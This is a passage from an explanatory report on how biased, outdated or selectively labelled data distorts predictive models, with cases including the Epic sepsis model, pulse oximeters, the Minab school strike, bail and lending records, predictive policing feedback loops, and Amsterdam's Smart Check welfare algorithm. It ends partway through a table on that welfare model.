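| Adult (income), married and unmarried | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime (US communities), white and other | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), men and women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin photographs), light and dark skin | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| German (credit), over 25 and younger | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
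| Compas (reoffending), white and Black | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables (employment), white and other | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Leaving a group out of the training data entirely can do damage that including a modest number of its members would prevent. Removing 80 percent of a group did not change the gap significantly in any of these comparisons, but removing everyone widened it significantly in two, both between men and women. The largest loss was in the Adult data, where the share of high-earning women identified by a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, fell from 54 to 34 percent when the training data contained no women. The share was 52 percent when a fifth of the women remained.

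Removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the gap for them, probably because only 7 percent of them had high incomes, compared with 45 percent of married people. A model trained only on married people predicts high incomes more often, so it correctly identifies more of the unmarried people who have them.

Flipping labels did more harm than removing people. In the Adult data, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels to negative widened the gap as much as removing every woman. Flipped labels did the most harm where the other features revealed a person's group, and they widened the gap less when the researchers deleted the most revealing features one at a time.

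The gap in the Compas row understates the harm. When all of Black defendants' positive labels were flipped, the true positive rate fell from 68 to 7 percent for Black defendants and from 85 to 22 percent for white defendants. The model couldn't distinguish the two groups well, so the wrong labels affected its predictions for both.

The results only weakly support the researchers' suggestion that, when 20 percent of positive labels are flipped, leaving the disadvantaged group out altogether may be better than including it. Omission gave a smaller average gap in six of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs, such as 1 point give or take 8 for women in the Adult data. Only the 13-point difference for unmarried people stands out clearly, and omission narrowed that gap by 7 points even when the labels were intact.

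The main result has limits. The "unaltered" test data still contain any faults in the original datasets. For example, software extracted the chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports and may have made mistakes. If a group's labels were already biased, its data were less useful for training, so removing them did less harm. The groups are also broad, and "other" combines people whose circumstances may have little in common. Most importantly, the result depends on features relating to the outcome in largely the same way across groups, as they apparently do in much of these data. The skin-lesion results from Rolf's and Alloula's teams show that missing groups or sources can matter in other data. Even in the data behind the main result, removing dark-skinned patients from the skin photographs produced a 3-point difference in balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative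 rates), whereas the unaltered data had produced a 1-point difference in the opposite direction.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse for not trying to include people. They recommend using scarce data from small groups for testing before using any for training. That is sensible, but 50 villagers are also too few for a precise test. If ten of them need help and the system misses five, the estimated miss rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

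### The Data Bias Profile

The same researchers combine three measurements into a *Data Bias Profile*, which developers can calculate from their own dataset without clean labels.

- Representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- Proxy strength is how well a classifier can identify the group from the other features, as in the table's second column.
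- Separation difference is how much better a model distinguishes positives from negatives in the advantaged group. It is meant to detect label bias.

The separation difference uses the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Write R(a, d) for this probability when the positive comes from group a and the negative from group d. Then

separation difference = ½ × [R(a, a) − R(d, d) + R(a, d) − R(d, a)]

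To test the profile, the researchers damaged datasets in known ways by removing people, flipping labels, or adding an artificial feature that revealed the group. Each measurement rose with the kind of damage it was meant to detect and changed fairly little under the others, except that the separation difference barely changed on Compas. The profile also predicted when deleting the single most revealing feature would reduce the gaps between groups. Deleting it greatly reduced the gaps in the Adult data, where the profile showed strong proxies for marital status, and hardly changed them in Folktables, where it showed weak proxies for race.

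The measure of label bias can miss serious bias, however. The researchers flipped labels at random among positive cases, so the mislabelled people still looked like positives and made positives and negatives in the group harder to separate. Errors in real records can follow a different pattern. When its flags are compared with the records, the county's earlier model separates positives from negatives equally well in the town and the villages. The separation difference is therefore zero, even though the records miss 40 percent of villagers in need.

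A high value is also ambiguous, because a group may be harder to predict even when its labels are perfect. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that numbers alone may not be enough to distinguish biased data from real differences between groups. They also set no thresholds for an acceptable profile. For now, a profile can help people decide what to ask about a dataset, but it is weak evidence that the dataset is sound.

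### Inputs that are wrong for some people

Even when the data includes everyone, the same reading from a faulty instrument can mean different things for different groups. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a finger, and skin pigment affects the result.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested the five fingertip models that NHS England supplied for home use in its COVID scheme. At any given true oxygen level, all five gave higher readings for patients with darker skin. When oxygen was high, the devices read too low for everybody, so darker skin made the readings more accurate. Below a level that varied by device, they read too high, so darker skin increased the error when patients were most likely to need treatment.

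This bias was small compared with the random scatter in the readings, and it barely affected the standard measure of overall accuracy. But clinicians act on cut-offs, and a small shift moves many patients across one. Among patients with darker skin, the devices missed low oxygen much more often and raised fewer false alarms. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, cites a study of patients whose oximeters showed oxygen saturation of 92 to 96 percent. The true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of the Black patients and 3.6 percent of the white patients.

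It is less certain whether the missed cases lead to unequal harm. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, finds that hidden low oxygen is likely more common among Black patients and that patients who have it fare worse. Few studies have examined whether the consequences differ by race, and their methods vary too much for a firm conclusion.

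A decision-support system that uses oximeter readings inherits their errors. It learns what a reading of 93 percent means mainly from the patients who make up most of the training data. Correct labels fix this only if another feature indicates skin tone. Without one, the model can't tell when the same reading reflects different oxygen levels in patients with different skin tones.

Evidence of how much this affects models in practice is limited. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested models that estimate the oxygen pressure in a patient's arteries from oximeter readings. The best model's typical error was about 5 percent larger for Black patients than for white patients. An older log-linear formula had almost the same error for both groups, though it was much less accurate overall. The comparison does not show whether the oximeters caused the difference.

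### Shortcuts: learning the hospital instead of the disease

A chest X-ray contains traces of where it was taken, such as the scanner's contrast or the style of the letters that mark left and right. These traces can predict the label even though they have nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

Suppose developers pool 1,000 images from a referral hospital, 300 of them from patients with pneumonia, with 1,000 from a screening clinic, 20 of them from patients with pneumonia. A model could learn only to recognise which site an image came from. If it flags every image from the hospital and none from the clinic, it catches 300 of the 320 cases, or 94 percent. Its chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one is 0.76, which looks like moderate skill. Within either site that chance is 0.5, the same as guessing, and the model misses all 20 sick patients at the clinic.

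Testing the model on held-out images from the same two sites would not reveal the problem, and training it on more images from those sites would only reinforce the false pattern. Developers can detect the problem by scoring the model on each site separately or by testing it at a third hospital.

Real models probably combine such traces with actual signs of disease, which makes a shortcut harder to spot. Alloula and colleagues found that technical attributes, such as the X-ray view or the source of a skin image, generally affected a model's internal representation more than patients' demographic characteristics did. That makes a shortcut possible but does not prove that the model uses one. The skin-lesion model's lower accuracy on images from an unfamiliar source could also come from differences in the patients or cameras.

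### The Epic sepsis model in new hospitals

A model can also use doctors' actions as a shortcut. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had noticed the problem.

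Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Several teams, including one led by Andrew Wong in 2021, then tested it on their own patients and found that it ranked them poorly and was badly calibrated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's ranking score ranged across such external tests from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, high enough that a developer who had seen only that result would have thought the model sound.

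Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version applied the same fixed weights everywhere. The second is trained locally and uses a clinical definition of sepsis as its label. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version was better at every site, with a ranking score between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Results still varied widely, even though every site had tuned the new model on its own past patients.

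| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Ranking score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital cannot copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases. The rate of sepsis also matters. At Michigan's chosen threshold, the model correctly leaves 83 percent of visits without sepsis unflagged. If it performed equally well at a hospital with MetroHealth's lower sepsis rate, the share of flagged visits that involved sepsis would fall from 13 to about 6 percent, because there would be fewer true cases among the false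 alarms.

The type of case probably matters too. The model did better where more cases began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research that found sepsis was more complex and harder to predict when it developed during a hospital stay.

The new model depends less on doctors already noticing the problem. When the researchers counted only the scores the model gave before the first relevant test or antibiotic order, its ranking score remained between 0.80 and 0.90. They also found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed the groups' sepsis rates.

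But most of the alerts are still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score for them. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The label counts only patients who eventually received antibiotics and a test for infection, so it omits anyone whose sepsis went untreated. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

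According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the improved version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Outdated records and the Minab strike

A record can also be correct when someone enters it but outdated by the time someone uses it. The resulting error is systematic because it affects only the places or people that have changed since the last check.

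On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the cause is a September Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline overstates the findings. The officials listed faulty intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts as well as over-reliance on AI.

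凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on the US coverage, describes how the old record went uncorrected. Years earlier, US intelligence had identified the site as military. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The correct information already existed, so collecting more would not have helped unless somebody had linked the two systems.

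The AI system, Maven, is a battlefield intelligence platform made by the US company Palantir. The officials said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

These positions are compatible, because software can work as designed while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform, which is a form of automation bias. No public evidence establishes that Maven selected the school or had access to the 2019 correction.

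The official inquiry has been slow. The Pentagon began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress to publish the results. Three days later, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN report carried in Egypt Independent, cited three sources who said military leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike.

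On 20 September, Erfan still described the Pentagon review as unreleased, and 凤凰网 reported that the United States had not publicly acknowledged responsibility for the strike. The strike and the deaths of many children are well established. The explanation involving old records and misplaced reliance on Maven is detailed and plausible, but it rests on press accounts of what US officials said. No published official finding had confirmed it by that date.

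## How do past decisions and the system's own advice distort the data?

Accurate, up-to-date records can still mislead if they have selective labels, meaning that past decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. For example, courts see outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, and lenders see repayments only from people they lent money to.

These selective labels do more damage than labels missing at random, because the judge or lender was trying to predict the same outcome as the model. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a court wants the probability that a person with certain features will miss their hearing, but a model trained on released defendants estimates that probability only for people with those features whom a judge chose to release.

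### What the records leave open

Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court. Judges release 600 of them, and 90 of the 600, or 15 percent, fail to appear. To work out the rate if judges had released everyone, let u be the unknown failure rate among the 400 they detained:

overall failure rate = (90 + 400 × u) / 1,000

The overall rate of missed court dates is 9 percent if all 400 detained defendants would have come to court and 49 percent if none would have, and the records are consistent with every value in between. With 100,000 defendants and the same proportions, the range would still be 9 to 49 percent, because its width equals the share of defendants whom judges detained.

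Both extremes are unlikely, but 15 percent is not a safe guess either, because it is right only if the detained defendants were exactly as risky as the released ones. That would mean the judges had no skill at spotting risk.

In lending, the range of possible default rates can be too wide to use. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, a US online lender that received 390,644 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16 percent. If the company had accepted every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2 to 89 percent. A German bank described in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, and 169 of them defaulted. If it had accepted everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 2 to 61 percent.

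### What narrows the range

The table shows how much different assumptions, or new evidence, would narrow the range for the 1,000 defendants. Each row after the second uses extra invented details, which the text explains.

| Assumption or new evidence | Failure rate if judges had released everyone |
|---|---|
| None | 9 to 49% |
| Detained defendants are at least as risky as released ones | 15 to 49% |
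| Recorded features explain the judges' decisions | 18.5% |
| A lenient and a strict judge received cases at random | 14.4 to 34.4% |
| Judges are right about 100 people whom all of them would detain | 19 to 49% |
| The court releases 40 of the 400 detained people at random | 21%, give or take 3 points |

**Recorded features.** Suppose the files record who has missed court before. Judges released 400 of the 500 defendants who had never missed court, and 32 of those released (8 percent) failed to appear. They released 200 of the 500 who had missed court, and 58 of those released (29 percent) failed to appear. If judges chose among people with the same history without regard to risk, the detained would have failed to appear at the same rates as the released. Releasing everyone would then have led to 40 + 145 = 185 failures among the 1,000 defendants, or 18.5 percent. Analysts get the same answer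 by counting each released person in the first group as 1.25 people and each one in the second as 2.5.

But judges see things that are not recorded in the file. If they detained people who seemed evasive in the courtroom, those people may be riskier than their history suggests. Suppose they would have failed twice as often as released defendants with the same history. The overall rate would then be 28 percent, but the records would be the same.

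Weighting also requires every kind of defendant to have some chance of release. De-Arteaga and her co-authors give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder, among other charges, may be ineligible for release. If judges never release anyone charged with murder, the data include no released murder defendants who could be given extra weight.

The features can differ too. LendingClub's files on rejected applicants contain a credit score and the amount requested. Its files on borrowers contain the midpoint of a range of scores, and sometimes an amount that staff had reduced. An analyst who matches the two groups on these fields is comparing different quantities.

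Lenders often go further and guess how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) found that reject inference has only modest potential to improve credit scores, and that correcting how lenders evaluate the scores is much more promising. *The price of a weak shadow variable* re-analyzes an earlier correction and concludes, more pessimistically, that the German bank's data cannot determine the quantity the correction was meant to adjust for.

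**Lenient and strict judges.** Suppose the court assigns 500 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient one releases 400 people, of whom 72 fail to appear. The strict one releases 200, of whom 18 fail to appear. The lenient judge's cases put the overall rate between 72/500 and 172/500, or 14.4 and 34.4 percent. The strict judge's cases put it between 3.6 and 63.6 percent. Random assignment makes the two sets of defendants alike, apart from chance, so the true rate must lie in both ranges.

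*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) applies this reasoning to about 595,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. "Misconduct" means missing court or being arrested for a new crime, so this measure partly reflects policing.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share released | 69.7% | 76.5% |
| Misconduct among those released | 32.9% | 26.9% |
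| Misconduct if all were released, no assumption | 22.9 to 53.2% | 20.6 to 44.1% |
| The same, using random assignment of judges | 32.3 to 43.5% | 28.1 to 39.2% |
| The same, extending a straight line through the judges' results | 40.0% | 33.5% |

The straight line gives a single figure by assuming that the pattern continues beyond the release rates of actual judges. The ranges in the row above it avoid that assumption and still imply that judges released white defendants 4.0 to 8.2 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Allowing for sampling error widens this to between 1.0 and 9.6 points.

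The method works only if assignment to judges is as good as random and a judge affects misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. The second condition fails if strict judges also set different fees or terms of supervision.

Many studies add a third condition, that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. Under this condition, all 54 extra failures in the invented court would come from the lenient judge's 200 extra releases, a rate of 27 percent. But judges may not rank defendants so consistently. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) tested the usual assumptions on 331,971 Philadelphia cases and rejected them for three of four types of offence, though not for all the cases pooled together. Analysts can drop the third condition when estimating what would happen if judges released everyone, because Kolesár and colleagues prove that it does not narrow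 the range in that case.

It is harder to assess a more modest reform that would require the strictest 90 percent of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10 percent. Based on random assignment alone, the misconduct rate among the additional Black defendants released could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, because the strict judges might release people whom no judge had released before. Kolesár and colleagues narrowed this range to between 45 and 58 percent by assuming a limit on how often judges disagree. They took the limit from appeal panels in São Paulo, where several judges rule on the same case, so the result depends on New York bail judges agreeing about as often as Brazilian appeal judges do.

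Agreement among experts can also supply missing labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova train a model to predict the human decision. If a case has less than a 5 percent chance of getting the decision that would reveal its outcome, they label it with the outcome that the experts' decision implies. In the court example, if every judge would detain the same 100 people, counting all 100 as people who would miss court raises the bottom of the range to 19 percent. The method fits bail poorly, because judges also agree when a law forbids release, and that agreement is not evidence that anyone would miss court.

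The researchers tested the method on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff choose which calls to investigate, and the label is whether the authorities remove the child from home within two years. With the real data, adding the experts' labels did not change overall performance, probably because staff were rarely certain that a call needed no investigation. In a partly simulated version with many obvious cases, the ordinary model did badly on those cases, but this did not show up in tests on cases with known outcomes.

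*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to records in which only one expert saw each case. Its method estimates whether a prediction of the human decision rests on many experts' past choices or just a few. This improved precision for children whom staff had treated as high-risk but whose risk the removal label did not capture. The method still assumes that experts who agree are right, but they may share a mistake or a prejudice, and the data alone cannot rule that out.

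**Random release.** Finally, the court could release 40 of the 400 detained defendants at random. If 12 of them fail to appear, the estimate for all 400 is 120, and the overall rate is (90 + 120)/1,000, or 21 percent, with a standard error of about 3 points. This method needs the fewest assumptions, but a released defendant may commit a crime that harms other people. A lender using this method risks losing money because, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes, it must lend to a random sample that includes high-risk applicants it would normally refuse.

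### Can anyone still measure accuracy and fairness?

When labels are selective, checking only the cases with known outcomes can mislead an auditor. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that equal results among accepted applicants do not guarantee equal results overall. One common test compares groups by the share of people who would repay a loan and who receive one. This test is useless on data from accepted applicants alone, because they all received loans and the share is therefore 100 percent in every group, however the lender behaves.

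Filling in missing outcomes with predictions can create a false gap between groups. Suppose a lender rejects 20 percent of one group and 60 percent of another, and its predictions overstate repayment by 10 percentage points among rejected applicants in both. Estimated repayment is 2 points too high in the first group and 6 points too high in the second. The 4-point difference comes entirely from the rejection rates. Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning method that limits this error, partly by accepting some applicants to learn about them. It performed nearly as well as a system that knew every outcome, but only in partly simulated tests.

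Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study when an auditor can be sure that a better rule exists without seeing the missing outcomes. They measure accuracy by the share of people in each group whom a rule misclassifies, and fairness by the gap between groups in how many people it flags. The auditor can calculate that gap without knowing any outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain.

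They assume the worst about the proposed replacement. For every hidden case, the auditor fills in the outcome the current rule predicted, which counts the current rule as right each time. Suppose the two rules disagree about 80 released defendants, and the replacement is right about 60 of them and wrong about 20. It makes 40 fewer errors there. If the rules also disagree about 30 detained defendants, the replacement can make at most 30 more errors on those cases, so it makes at least 10 fewer overall. If they disagree about 50, it could make as many as 10 more errors overall, and the auditor can't tell from the records which rule is better.

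Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that checking this one worst case is enough. If no replacement beats the current rule there, the records are consistent with the current rule already being as good as any that uses the same features. Otherwise, a single replacement reduces errors in both groups without widening the fairness gap, whatever the hidden outcomes are.

The proof applies only if both outcomes appear in the records for every kind of case, which excludes defendants whom no judge may release. In October 2026 the researchers were still developing a statistical test for this approach and applications to real data. They also show that weighting recovers the exact error rates if recorded features fully explain the earlier decisions and every kind of case had some chance of selection. They warn that this may fail when decision-makers used unrecorded "soft information", such as interviews.

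### Feedback loops in predictive policing

The problem compounds when a system's own advice determines what enters its next training set. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Officers then find crime where they patrol and add it to the same records.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B, each with its own colour. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn.

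Suppose the areas have the same amount of crime and, to keep the example short, the officer discovers a crime on every visit. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Balls in the morning | Chance of going to A | Officer goes to | Balls in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 A, 1 B | 50% | A | 2 A, 1 B |
| 2 | 2 A, 1 B | 67% | A | 3 A, 1 B |
| 3 | 3 A, 1 B | 75% | B | 3 A, 2 B |
| 4 | 3 A, 2 B | 60% | A | 4 A, 2 B |

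Area A now has twice as many balls as B only because of where the officer went. More days will not correct this, because the shares eventually settle at random values whose odds depend on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every final split is equally likely. With 600 balls for A and 400 for B at the start, A's share will probably settle near 60 percent, so the old records permanently affect the result.

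Now suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent of the time. In proportion to crime, B should get 11/21, or 52 percent, of the visits. But B's share of new discoveries depends on both its crime rate and its share of visits. If s is B's current share of the balls, then

B's expected share of new balls = 0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

B's share of the new balls is always larger than its current share, s. When B has 50 percent of the balls, it gets 52.4 percent of the new ones, and when it has 90 percent, it gets 90.8 percent. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share tends to 100 percent with probability 1, even though its crime rate is only slightly higher.

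That result describes the very long run. With rates this close, B's pile grows roughly as the 1.1th power of A's, so if they start equal, B's will be only about twice as large by the time A's has grown a thousandfold. The loop is faster when the areas differ more or when the system discards old data. In simulations based on drug crime in Oakland, California, each ball had a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn model was assigning all patrols to the area with the most crime. When that area was compared with the second-busiest in the records, estimated drug use justified assigning it only 57 percent of patrols.

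#### Correcting the loop

The system can correct for this by discarding discoveries more often in places that police visit more often. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, and police find a crime on 10 percent of their visits to each. If A gets 900 visits and B gets 100, officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The system discards each discovery in A with a probability of 90 percent and each one in B with a probability of 10 percent, which leaves about 9 in each area. This works on the same principle as giving extra weight to released defendants who resemble those in jail, and it requires some visits to both areas.

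Residents' reports also weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose crime rates are 10 percent in A and 20 percent in B, and the system gives equal weight to reports and discoveries. B should get 67 percent of patrols. It would eventually get all of them if the system used discoveries alone, and it gets 73 percent with reports added. The reports continue to provide evidence from A, but the discoveries still over-represent B. Ensign and colleagues therefore apply their correction to discoveries and keep every report.

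They also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial system that assumes each crime, much like an earthquake, raises the chance of another nearby. In year-long simulations, the uncorrected forecasts varied wildly and did not settle at the right level, even with many reports from residents. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but centered on roughly the right level.

All these results are proofs or simulations. The Oakland study used real police records, but it used estimates of drug use in place of actual crime, and the model did not direct any real patrols. The correction also assumes that discoveries and reports reflect true crime rates. If residents of one area distrust the police and rarely call, the corrected system will still send too few patrols there. Measuring a feedback loop in a working police force would require records of where officers went and an independent measure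 of crime.

The German bank is a real example of the first half of a feedback loop. It used a scorecard with 13 characteristics to decide which applicants to accept, so a new model trained on the accepted applicants' repayments learns only from people the old scorecard approved. The bank's data do not show whether this made later errors worse.

### When a harmful prediction comes true

Advice can also change the outcome itself. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model bases its predictions only on how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the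 hospital stops treating them, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

Some invented numbers show what happens. There are 100 patients of each kind.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
| Patients whom the model classifies correctly | 60% | 70% |
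| Ranking score (0.5 is guessing) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with slow-growing cases will survive and that those with fast-growing cases will die. Withholding treatment kills 20 more patients within six months, and each death makes a wrong prediction correct. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

A model can also appear less accurate because it helps patients. Suppose 100 people have a 30 percent risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10 percent risk. Doctors give medication to the high-risk group, and its risk falls to 15 percent. The treatment prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's ranking score drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital might then withdraw the model as inaccurate.

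van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when these patterns occur in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy of treating everyone or nobody. If treatment always makes the predicted outcome more likely, and doctors reserve it for people with a high predicted chance of that outcome, the ranking score rises. Whether this is good or bad depends on the old policy. If everyone used to get a life-prolonging treatment, the model takes it away from people who would benefit. If nobody did, the model gives it to people who benefit, and the ranking score rises in that case too.

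This evidence is also theoretical and includes no patient data. In simulations, the researchers found harmful self-fulfilling models at ordinary treatment effects, some with ranking scores that rose by more than 0.1. They suggest that a low score after deployment, such as the one Wong's team found for Epic's sepsis model in 2021, might sometimes mean that doctors acted on the warnings and prevented the outcome. This possibility needs to be checked, and it does not establish that the sepsis model worked.

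#### What unchanged calibration means

Checking calibration does reveal the change. The radiotherapy model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 20 percent survived. The heart model predicted a 30 percent risk of heart attack, but 15 percent of patients had one. Both models' predictions are now wrong, although the first model did harm and the second did good.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, then for every kind of patient either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions, even though stable calibration is normally considered a success.

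The conclusion goes a little too far, because a treatment can matter in ways the predicted outcome does not capture. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not help them. The proof also assumes a single yes-or-no feature. With many features, the new policy could help some people and harm others with the same score, and these effects could cancel out, leaving the model calibrated.

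### Retraining on data the model has changed

When a model's performance drops, developers often retrain it on recent data. For the heart model, this could undo the benefit. Only 15 percent of treated high-risk patients now have heart attacks, so a new model that ignores treatment will predict a 15 percent risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients above 20 percent, they will stop giving this group medication, and the risk will return to 30 percent.

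Selective labels can make retraining go wrong even when the advice does not change anyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant and all of them succeed. Each time developers retrain it on accepted applicants, the best-fitting model predicts success with the highest confidence they allow, because the data contain no failures. Guessing the missing outcomes, known as reject inference, may not help. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates in which reject inference, repeated over a cycle of retraining, could raise accuracy while recall (the true positive rate) collapsed.

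A better target is the outcome under each possible decision, such as a patient's chance of survival with and without radiotherapy. Estimating both chances requires data on similar patients, some of whom received radiotherapy and some of whom did not. The hospital's old records contain no untreated patients, and its new ones contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours. Comparing the two periods would reveal the fall in survival from 40 to 20 percent, but other changes at the hospital could also explain it.

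Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend trials that randomly assign some caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers without access. Outside medicine, Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the programme as a whole, so the result does not show how much the predictions contributed.

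## What happened when governments used risk scores to check benefit claims?

Benefit offices usually learn whether a claim was wrong only if somebody investigated it, so their records have selective labels. The recorded outcome is also often one official's opinion. Amsterdam tried to build a fair model from such records and let journalists test it, so a lot is known about the result.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

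When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to an official quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city had reason to be careful because Dutch national authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

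Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year.

The model used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the public register of government algorithms, describes how one enforcement officer checked the flag, a second investigated, and an employee of another department decided on the application.

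The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, men 14 percent more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

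Lighthouse Reports' figures for this first version show how much depends on the measure.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
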